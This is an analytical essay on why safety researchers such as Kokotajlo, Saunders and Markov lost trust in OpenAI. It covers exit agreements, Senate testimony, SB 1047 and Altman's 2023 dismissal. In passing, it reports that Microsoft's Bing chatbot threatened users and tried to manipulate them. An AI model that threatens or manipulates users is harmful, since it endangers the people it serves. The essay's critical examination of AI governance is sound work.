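The estimate is Kokotajlo's own, made four months after he left OpenAI, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. Press reports make it plausible. The Decoder and Goldman between them name 15 safety researchers, including Kokotajlo, who had left since November 2023, but it is unclear whether he was counting the same people. Not all of the 15 gave up, since OpenAI dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

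Kokotajlo suspected that the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for what would follow, but he said he could not speak for all of them. A fall from 30 to 16 also overstates the overall loss of safety work, because OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models. Kokotajlo said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

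OpenAI did not give its own figure for the departures. A spokesperson told Goldman that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The company had given Roose the same statement in June about the open letter. It is a weak reply to Kokotajlo because it does not address how many people had left, why they had gone or what he had said about the India test. Some of OpenAI's actions were a better answer. It told Roose that employees could use an anonymous integrity hotline. In May it had formed a committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. It was too early to tell whether any of this would slow down a launch, which Kokotajlo had complained the earlier safety board failed to do.

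### Whether the verdict follows from the forecast

A sceptic could reply that Kokotajlo's opinion of OpenAI simply follows from his opinion of AI. Someone who expects AGI within three years and thinks it will probably end in catastrophe is likely to find any company that sells AI products reckless. Many prominent researchers did not share those expectations. Goldman lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought AGI was decades away and talk of a threat to humanity was overhyped. If they are right, a company that put most of its effort into products in 2024 was not neglecting anything urgent.

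Kokotajlo answered this in his June statement. "Reasonable minds can disagree about whether AGI will happen soon", he wrote, but he thought it foolish to put so few resources into preparing for it. This argument holds even if the chance of early AGI is lower than his 50%, as long as it is high enough to justify preparing. It is harder to decide how much preparation is enough, because that depends on the probability. Thirty researchers may be far too few if AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2027, but quite reasonable if the chance is one in a hundred.

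The answer works better against OpenAI than it would against most companies, because some of its own people spoke in similar terms. Altman said in January 2024 that AGI was conceivable in the "reasonably close-ish future". Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, says that planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028 was the team's official public mission. A company that talks like this and then prepares as if AGI were decades away can be criticized by its own standards. But The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's leaders may have come to think near-term AGI less feasible, and notes that Altman had begun to say that scaling up existing systems would not be enough.

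Some of what Kokotajlo reported does not depend on any forecast. Whether Microsoft had the board's approval in India is a question of fact, and the exit agreement would have been just as harsh if AGI were a century away. Taken alone, though, these acts would support only a complaint about weak procedures and an unfair contract. Someone who shares none of his fear will find it hard to conclude from them, as he did, that OpenAI would fail when it mattered most.

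Fear of the technology cannot fully explain Kokotajlo's resignation, since he chose to join OpenAI. He told Goldman that he did not regret joining and had probably made a positive difference. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, he took the risk while his trust was high enough and left when it no longer was. His forecasts had also become more alarming since he predicted AGI in 2050, so the risk he perceived had risen too. His statements do not show how much lower trust and higher perceived risk each contributed to his decision, and he may not know himself.

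### Incentives, and his work since

In the same interview, Kokotajlo gave an explanation that does not require anyone at OpenAI to be dishonest. He said that which views seem reasonable inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on "the incentives that the people are under". He was therefore not surprised that each company decided it would be good for humanity if it won the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". He had hinted at this in April, when he wrote to his team about "rationalising our actions". Two years later, Zarkesh said much the same about Anthropic.

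In 2025 Kokotajlo became better known for forecasting than for his resignation. He now runs the AI Futures Project and was behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people. In May, Douthat (2025) interviewed him about it for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. By September he was arguing that AGI could arrive by 2029. He has also argued for rules that would apply to every lab. On The Cognitive Revolution, he and the policy writer Dean W. Ball discussed transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which would give outsiders more to rely on than a company's word.

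## William Saunders's resignation and Senate testimony

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024, about two months before Kokotajlo. He had spent three years on its alignment team, which later became the Superalignment team, looking for ways to catch language models' mistakes and understand how the models work internally. In *William S's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, he listed this work and the date he left but gave no reason for leaving.

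Saunders began explaining his resignation in June, after signing the open letter that Kokotajlo had helped to organise. He appeared that week on the podcast Your Undivided Attention, and the producers' summary of the episode, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety*, gives his reason as "systemic issues at OpenAI". In July he gave his best-known explanation to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz: "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". According to Windows Central, he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI's path was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. He said the company was on a "trajectory to change the world", but that its priorities when it released things were "more like a product company".

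The Apollo programme and the Titanic were both ambitious and dangerous, so Saunders's comparison depends on how well their builders prepared for failure. Tangermann's *Safety Theater* quotes him as saying that the Titanic may have been called "unsinkable". It sank with too few lifeboats for everyone on board. He also said that Apollo 13 had many measures for getting its crew home, according to *Former OpenAI employee*. He was accusing OpenAI of overconfidence, not of lying. But the comparison is only an analogy, and nobody could check it.

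### How he lost trust

Saunders gave a fuller account at the end of August in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He writes that he saw warning signs in how OpenAI's leaders made decisions about current models, and that he proposed ideas to those in power and felt they ignored him. He doesn't say what the ideas were, but he describes one dispute in detail.

The dispute was over the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring how dangerous its models are. The highest risk level, Critical, covered models that could, for example, create a new biological threat capable of killing millions or carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical. When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a model. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might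 impose a risk on the whole world if it thought that was right.

Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing models rated High or Critical unless it first reduced the risk. OpenAI agreed, and Saunders gives it some credit for this. The episode weakens his complaint that the leaders ignored him, because they changed the policy on perhaps the most important question he raised. He was still uneasy because the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough to release. A Safety Advisory Group would give advice but had no power to stop a release.

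Saunders writes that the board's dismissal and reinstatement of Altman in November 2023 made him stop trusting that the old board could govern and that OpenAI's leadership was "acting in good faith". He had already decided to resign, and planned to leave mostly quietly, when he received OpenAI's exit agreement, which "broke my trust completely". The agreement therefore better explains why he spoke out than why he left.

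His essay also describes a warning sign for people in his position: they don't trust those in charge to behave responsibly, and they see nothing holding those leaders accountable. He thinks the safest default in that case is to leave. This is close to Mayer and colleagues' point that outside control can substitute for trust.

### What he told the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The first of his two main claims about OpenAI's conduct concerned security. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, describes "long periods of time" in which vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers at the company" bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

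This claim is specific enough for OpenAI to check against its security records, but outsiders have much less information to check it against. Saunders gave no dates and did not describe the vulnerabilities, which may have been prudent. He also did not say that anyone had used them. By his account, insiders could exploit the weakness, but it would also have helped a foreign intelligence service that recruited one of those hundreds of engineers.

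Saunders's second claim was that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities, though he acknowledged that the company had pioneered some of this testing. His written statement gives no example of a test that OpenAI cut short, but under questioning he explained how this could happen. In the hearing transcript (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), he says that OpenAI would often start telling customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do. He added that the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers, because one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity".

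Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified beside him and gave two examples. The first was Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. The second was the launch of GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant, one day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it. People inside the company had raised concerns that they could not fully carry out its safety commitments before that launch. Toner had left the board by then and was passing on other people's concerns, but a launch date set with a competitor in mind fits the pattern Saunders described.

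Near the end of his statement, Saunders said he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". The words "by themselves" matter because he was objecting to OpenAI making those decisions without outside checks, not claiming that its leaders were bad people or that the company could never act well. He said that the incentives to put rapid development first "apply to the entire industry", and he asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, an independent oversight body and outside testing before and after deployment. Like Kokotajlo, he wanted changes that replacing the chief executive could not achieve.

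Saunders also predicted that OpenAI would claim to be improving, and said that he and others who had resigned "doubt they will be ready in time". There had already been some improvement, as OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to share their models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, before and after deployment. This was the kind of outside testing Saunders wanted, although it was voluntary.

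Toner was more cautious than Saunders. Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's 2023 testimony that OpenAI tests extensively and brings in external experts before it releases any new system. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real questions were how much testing was enough, who decided and under what incentives. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

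### The letter on SB 1047

A month before the hearing, Saunders and Kokotajlo had made a broader accusation against OpenAI. California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety and security protocol, and would have protected employees who reported serious risks to the state's attorney general. OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August 2024. The next day, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems" (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 2024).

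They did not explain each of the three adverbs, but the incidents they listed show roughly what each could mean. "Safely" could refer to the India test and the Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and had threatened users and tried to manipulate them. But Microsoft ran both products, and it went ahead in India without the joint safety board's approval. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote only that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India", without saying who deployed it.

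"Honestly" is the most serious of the three terms. It raises the issue of OpenAI's integrity, which Kokotajlo's resignation statements had mostly avoided and which Saunders left out of his reason for resigning when he testified a month later. The supporting evidence is a series of mismatches between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. For example, the company claimed "strict internal security controls" despite a major breach and other internal security concerns.

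The word "responsibly" could cover almost everything on the list, including the exit agreements and the dismissal of a colleague "in part for raising concerns about security practices". The colleague was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI says it dismissed over leaks. Both explanations can be true, and it is unclear from the letter how much each contributed to the dismissal.

Saunders and Kokotajlo mainly accused Altman of reversing his position on regulation. He had asked Congress for government intervention and had said that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", a line they took from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it", they wrote. They argued that the bill mostly required things OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily, and that the company's objections "don't seem in good faith".

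OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had set out the company's objections in a letter the day before (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's aim of safe development but wanted Congress to make the rules. He argued that dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that states would weaken that expertise if they competed for the few available experts. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and he named three federal AI bills that OpenAI supported.

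When Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter came out, a spokesperson said that OpenAI "strongly" disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and pointed to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). This reply defended the company's position on the bill but did not address the incidents on the list. Kwon had written his letter a day earlier, so it could not have addressed them either.

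OpenAI has a reasonable defence against the charge of inconsistency. Altman made his best-known call for regulation to Congress, and a company can want a national law without wanting fifty state ones. OpenAI repeated its preference for federal rules in a later letter to Newsom. The critics have the stronger case on the question of good faith. They pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving away, and that Congress could override it later. Saunders added in his essay that OpenAI could have proposed months earlier that the state law expire once a similar federal law existed. Anthropic had asked for changes and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial on balance. None of this proves that Kwon was insincere, but if OpenAI wanted binding rules and objected only to a state setting them, it had an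 obvious compromise to offer.

In the same essay, Saunders also criticised Anthropic for persuading legislators to remove from the bill a new state body that would have advised on frontier models. He judged OpenAI's position much worse, but he held both companies to the same standard. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### Whether the facts are enough

Some of the events in the letter happened after Saunders resigned in February 2024, so they cannot have been among his reasons. Jan Leike resigned in May, and OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047 in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by that opposition, so it confirmed a judgment they had already made. Saunders based his own judgment more on the security gaps, the argument over Critical models and the board crisis.

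A reader could accept all these facts and conclude only that OpenAI ran its safety work like an ordinary fast-growing software company. To lose confidence in how it would handle AGI, the reader must also believe that the company would keep the same habits once its models became truly dangerous. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that the incidents had caused no catastrophe only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". That is true, but it can also support OpenAI, because if the theft of GPT-4 would not have been a disaster, the company had less reason to guard it closely and could have planned to tighten security later.

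Good security takes time to build, and nobody knows how long OpenAI had, which weakens this defence. Saunders thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. His doubt that OpenAI would be ready in time therefore depends on a forecast, much as Kokotajlo's verdict does, and Toner's answer to Hawley implied the same.

The weaker conclusion, that companies should not make these decisions by themselves, needs much less support. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, reports in *Scoop* on a long conversation with Saunders in August 2024. Marcus did not expect AGI within a few years, but he fully agreed with Saunders that nobody had solved the problem of governing these companies. If a chief executive can legally overrule his safety advisers, outsiders have good reason to want a check on him even if he has never misused that power. The incidents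 Saunders reported strengthen the case, because they suggest that OpenAI set aside its internal rules when a launch was at stake. But in this argument they give little indication of whether OpenAI was worse than its rivals, so they do not explain why someone should leave OpenAI in particular.

California has since passed an AI safety law, SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI may have broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". When Saunders resigned, OpenAI and its critics would have been arguing over a voluntary promise, but a violation of SB 53 could cost the company millions of dollars in fines.

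## OpenAI's exit agreements and Todor Markov's charge of dishonesty

Kokotajlo and Saunders objected to the exit agreements OpenAI gave them. In April 2025 Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, told a federal court that Altman had lied to employees about the agreements, and that this had changed his view of Altman as a person.

### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which could be worth far more than their salaries. Employees at most companies treat vested equity as their own, but OpenAI employees could still lose theirs. Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled staff equity, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would forfeit all of it. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, but OpenAI's also included a promise to stay silent.

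*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), the Vox report that broke the story, describes an agreement that barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about the people who may have signed, quotes part of the agreement, which banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Because a disparaging statement can be true, the ban went well beyond defamation. Anyone who broke it could be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, without limit. In exchange, departing employees received only the equity they had already earned.

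In two cases that Vox reviewed for a second report, the termination documents expired after seven days rather than 60, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

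Most people gave in and signed. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. He might keep his units but have no way to sell them. OpenAI could carry out this threat and still say accurately that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox could not establish who had authorised the new threat.

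### One week in May 2024

Piper's first report came out on 17 May, the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. She asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, and the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

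Altman apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". At first the only remedy he offered was for former employees to contact him privately, as the blogger Zvi noted in *OpenAI*. People who feared retaliation for criticising the company would first have had to identify themselves to its chief executive.

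Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago". At least some people at OpenAI therefore knew about the problem weeks before the first report, and the company had not yet told former employees that their equity was safe.

On 22 May Vox published its second report, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Different executives had signed different parts of the arrangement.

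| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, dated 10 April 2023 | Leavers lose vested equity without a general release within 60 days; the company may cancel the equity of anyone it dismisses and decides who may sell | Altman, whose name accounts for all three signatures |
| Separation letter | Leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units | Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people |
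| Exit agreement | Leavers may not disparage OpenAI or disclose the agreement | Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer |

Vox asked OpenAI how the equity clauses could have entered the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused and did not answer the question.

The same day, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise had been mutual. On 23 May it sent former staff a memo. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not someone had signed the agreement.

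The concession was large, but it did not fully protect former employees' right to sell their equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This would reassure those who had joined a competitor more than those who had criticised the company.

### The brief and the declaration

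Almost a year later, on 11 April 2025, the law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a request for twelve former employees to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded. The twelve included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Steven Adler. According to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), most of them had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy.

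Their brief was mainly about structure. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the company planned to hand operational control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The former employees argued that nonprofit control had been a condition of their joining. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit* reports their claim that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. They also pointed to a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, another safety-minded project in some circumstances. They wrote that shareholders in control of the company would instead have a reason to "race ahead to catch up". This argument is about incentives and would apply under any chief executive.

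Markov's three-page declaration, which accompanied the brief, was about Altman. According to Futurism's summary, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the non-disparagement terms, and Vox then published documents with his signature. Markov concluded that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he had known about and been involved in the practice. He inferred that Altman was also "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics", including OpenAI's commitment to its charter. Markov came to see the charter as "a smokescreen" to attract idealistic recruits while "providing no real check" on the company's growth. He wrote that the later plan to restructure further convinced him that the charter and mission had been a facade "all along".

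Markov names an act to support his charge of dishonesty and gives enough of his reasoning for others to examine it, whereas Amodei had made a similar charge of insincerity without publicly naming one. Markov is still a borderline case of resigning over lost confidence, because in the passages the press quoted from his declaration, he explains why he stopped believing Altman but does not give this as his reason for leaving.

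When he wrote the declaration, Markov was working at Anthropic, a direct competitor that stood to gain in reputation from OpenAI's troubles. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". These statements make it hard to dismiss him as merely speaking for a rival, though they are not evidence of what Altman knew.

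OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its business was taking the same legal form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The comparison doesn't address the brief's complaint that OpenAI had recruited people by promising them something different, though it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a public benefit corporation is unfit to build AGI.

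No court has ruled on Markov's charge. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it consisted of factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. At the 2026 trial of Musk's case, Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the nonprofit, so it does not settle what Altman knew about exit paperwork in 2023.

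### What the signatures prove

Altman's signature shows that he formally approved documents under which leavers could lose vested equity, but not that he read the relevant passages or still remembered them 13 months later. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and incorporation papers are among the least likely to be read closely. Quartz and Vox both inferred what he knew from the documents he had signed. Quartz wrote that they "suggest Altman did know". Vox, which had the documents, said that they complicated his claim, and found it hard to understand how the executives could have signed them "without realizing this situation was happening".

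The clauses Vox found in the incorporation documents Altman signed required a general release. The promise never to criticise OpenAI was in the exit agreement, which Lightcap signed. Altman could have known that leavers had to sign a release to keep their equity, and assumed it was the usual promise not to sue. In that case he would not have known about the practice Markov says he lied about, although Markov had good reason to think he did.

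This explanation helps Altman less with his own apology, which concerned the provision on cancelling equity in the documents he had signed. If "this" in "i did not know this was happening" meant the provision itself, he had not read it, had forgotten it, or was making a false statement. If he meant that staff were using the provision to pressure people, he could have been telling the truth. Both readings are possible, and Altman could have cleared the matter up by saying which one he meant.

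The case against Kwon is stronger. He signed a letter that told departing employees, in one plain sentence, that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. It would be hard to sign such a letter without noticing its purpose. He also took the blame for the delay in catching the problem. But Markov's declaration is about Altman, and what Kwon knew is only weak evidence of what Altman knew.

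An email or a witness placing Altman in a discussion of the clause before May 2024 would settle the question, as would a lawyer's account of handing him the signature pages without explaining them. It would also help to know whether anyone told him when the team "caught" the provision in April. On the published evidence, Altman quite likely knew more than he admitted, but this is well short of certain.

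If Altman approved the clauses without reading them, he gave his company nearly unlimited power over its employees' savings without knowing it. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, that is closer to a failure of ability than of integrity, and Altman partly conceded it when he wrote that he should have known. A researcher could reasonably lose confidence in such a leader without thinking him a liar.

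### From one lie to a character

Suppose that Altman did lie. Markov went on to conclude that he was a person of low integrity who was probably lying about other things too. That inference is often sensible, since a lie is evidence of how a person will act when the truth is embarrassing. But honest people also lie occasionally, particularly when they are caught out in front of their staff.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one lie should change an employee's opinion of her chief executive. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he lies whenever it suits him. An executive of that kind would falsely deny knowing about an embarrassing policy 80% of the time, and a more honest one 20% of the time. If she learns for certain that his denial was false, she should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that it was false, she should raise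 it to about 28%. Neither figure is high enough to count as "very likely". To reach that conclusion, she would need to have had a lower opinion of him at the start or to know of more incidents, and Markov may have had both from his time at the company. Other people's evidence about Altman's candour, including the board's reasons for dismissing him in 2023, therefore matters more to the judgment than the exit agreements do.

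The inference about the charter is even weaker. The people who wrote it may have meant every word, then become unwilling to keep to it once there were investors to satisfy. The restructuring plan is good evidence for Markov's claim that the charter provided no real check, but poor evidence that OpenAI used it as a facade "all along", because a sincere promise later abandoned for money would look the same from outside.

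The exit agreements bear on how OpenAI would behave near AGI because they restricted who could speak. A company can treat its leavers harshly and still test its models with care, so harsh terms about holiday pay would tell us very little. But outsiders will depend heavily on warnings from staff if a lab is about to deploy something dangerous, and OpenAI had arranged its contracts so that the people who knew most could not give such warnings after they left. This would be a reason for concern even if Altman had never seen the documents, because the company enforced the policy for about five years under leaders who said they wanted outside scrutiny.

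In OpenAI's favour, it abandoned the clause within a week of the first report and went further than Altman's apology had promised. That suggests publicity can correct the company's conduct. But by Kwon's account, the company had already known about the problem for about a month, which is less reassuring about decisions that outsiders never hear of.

### What the silence hides

The clause also made it harder to know what other former employees thought of the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, and only five had publicly reported being released when the post appeared. Since signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders easily took their silence to mean that they had no serious criticism.

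If 100 people leave a lab, 30 of them having lost trust in its leaders, and nine in ten sign the exit agreement whether or not they have lost trust, only three of the 30 can speak about it. An outsider sees three critics and 97 quiet departures, and may well conclude that the critics are cranks. The three would also be unusual, because they were angry enough or financially secure enough to turn the money down. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, is an example of someone angry enough.

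The exit agreements still allowed departing staff to praise OpenAI. When Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ...". In a comment under the LessWrong post, Piper named him as someone with a mutual non-disparagement agreement, the kind that OpenAI did not cancel. Nobody has shown that he was insincere, and such an agreement did not oblige him to praise the company. But it would have barred him from saying the opposite, so his message is weak evidence of his confidence, and his failure to criticise the company since then is even weaker evidence.

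Piper thought that Anthropic's leaders probably had mutual agreements too. If Amodei had one, it may have been a reason, besides courtesy, for his mild explanations in 2021 and 2023. It cannot fully explain them, because he accused OpenAI's leaders of insincerity in 2025 and there is no sign that the company had released him.

Some people who signed doubt that the clause silenced them much. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote under the same post that she had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity. Jacob Hilton, who had also signed and later joined the brief in Musk's case, suspected that some people had never noticed the clause. He pointed out that suing a former employee over a safety concern would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so the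 main effect came from how constrained each person felt, which nobody has measured.

The release in May 2024 partly tested whether the clause was what had kept former employees quiet. If it had been the only thing holding back hundreds of critics, many of them should have spoken up that summer. Some did, including Saunders, who began to explain himself in June, but most people said nothing, not even that they were free to speak. Piper was still confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her they had been released, and they had no obvious trait in common that would explain why OpenAI had picked them.

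The others' silence afterward still does not show that they were content. One former employee, who had left when OpenAI was only a nonprofit, said his release from the non-disparagement clause did not seem to cover his promise to keep the agreement secret, so he had to ask permission before saying he had been released. Hilton added that most people do not want to attach their names to a controversy. Barnes thought the clause had always mattered less than researchers' wish to look neutral, the labs' informal power over people who still want to work with them, and confidentiality agreements, which cover almost anything a person learned while working at a lab.

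Adler's case supports her. He left months after OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork, yet in his first public explanation he accused nobody there of wrongdoing. By April 2025 he had joined a brief accusing the company of betraying its mission.

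## Sam Altman's dismissal, his return and the later evidence about his candour

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that after "a deliberative review process" the directors had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered their work and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.

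The board then consisted of Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return, according to Good Morning America. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

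The letter is strong evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but weaker evidence that they trusted him. Most of them could not judge the board's charge, because the board had not explained it. They also had a practical reason to sign, since OpenAI's executives were warning that the company would not survive without him. Sutskever signed too, although he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

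There were also too few safety staff to noticeably affect the total. Kokotajlo counted about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, which is less than 4% of 800. Even if all of them had refused to sign, "nearly all" would still have been accurate.

Even so, the letter counts in Altman's favour. Sutskever later said under oath that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. If most of them had found Altman deceitful in their own dealings with him, many would probably have welcomed it.

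The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. That was alarming for anyone who had relied on the board to restrain the chief executive, whether or not Altman had misled the directors. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders did not think AGI could be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions.

### What OpenAI published of its review

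The new board set up a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review. OpenAI (2023) announced that December that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings, expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and returned Altman to the board.

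According to the summary, the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them. The summary does not say whether they were right. It says the board acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a judgment about how serious the conduct was. The Decoder reported that the review had exonerated Altman and found the dismissal unjustified, but the published text does not go that far.

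The firm did criticise the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in their announcement. Sutskever later agreed that the process was "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience.

D'Angelo's position also supports Altman's case. He was on the board that dismissed Altman and, by Sutskever's account, had probably asked for the memo against him. Four months later, he was on the board that unanimously called Altman and Brockman the right leaders for OpenAI. D'Angelo may have changed his mind because of something he learned from the review, or he may have concluded that the company could not withstand a second attempt to remove Altman.

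Outsiders cannot tell which, because they have only the summary, and the committee that published it also recommended keeping Altman. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish, but according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 found that the inquiry never produced a written report. If so, OpenAI has no fuller document to release.

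The review concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Commentators had often assumed otherwise. Lawfare, for example, wrote that the board had doubted Altman would candidly share safety-relevant information, though the board had not said this. Later allegations suggest that the board lost trust in Altman over how he reported to it, including on safety, which would be consistent with the review's conclusion.

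### How safety staff read the events

The dismissal and return ended Saunders's trust that OpenAI's leaders were acting in good faith, and the change of directors nearly settled the question for Kokotajlo. Others described a similar effect anonymously. *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, Samuel's article for Vox, reported that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman, according to sources including the one who spoke of falling dominoes. The article offered this as an explanation for Sutskever's departure in May 2024, after people on social media had asked "What did Ilya see?" and speculated that a terrifying new system had scared him away.

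The sources had a good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened the equity of anyone who criticised the company. But anonymity makes their evidence harder to weigh, because readers cannot tell how many of them had dealt with Altman directly and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. They accused Altman of being manipulative and of contradicting his public statements on safety. These are mainly judgments of character, and nobody could check the second without an example. Fortune (2024) said it was "not clear" how directly Altman was involved in the departures, but found it hard to believe that the tone he set had nothing to do with them.

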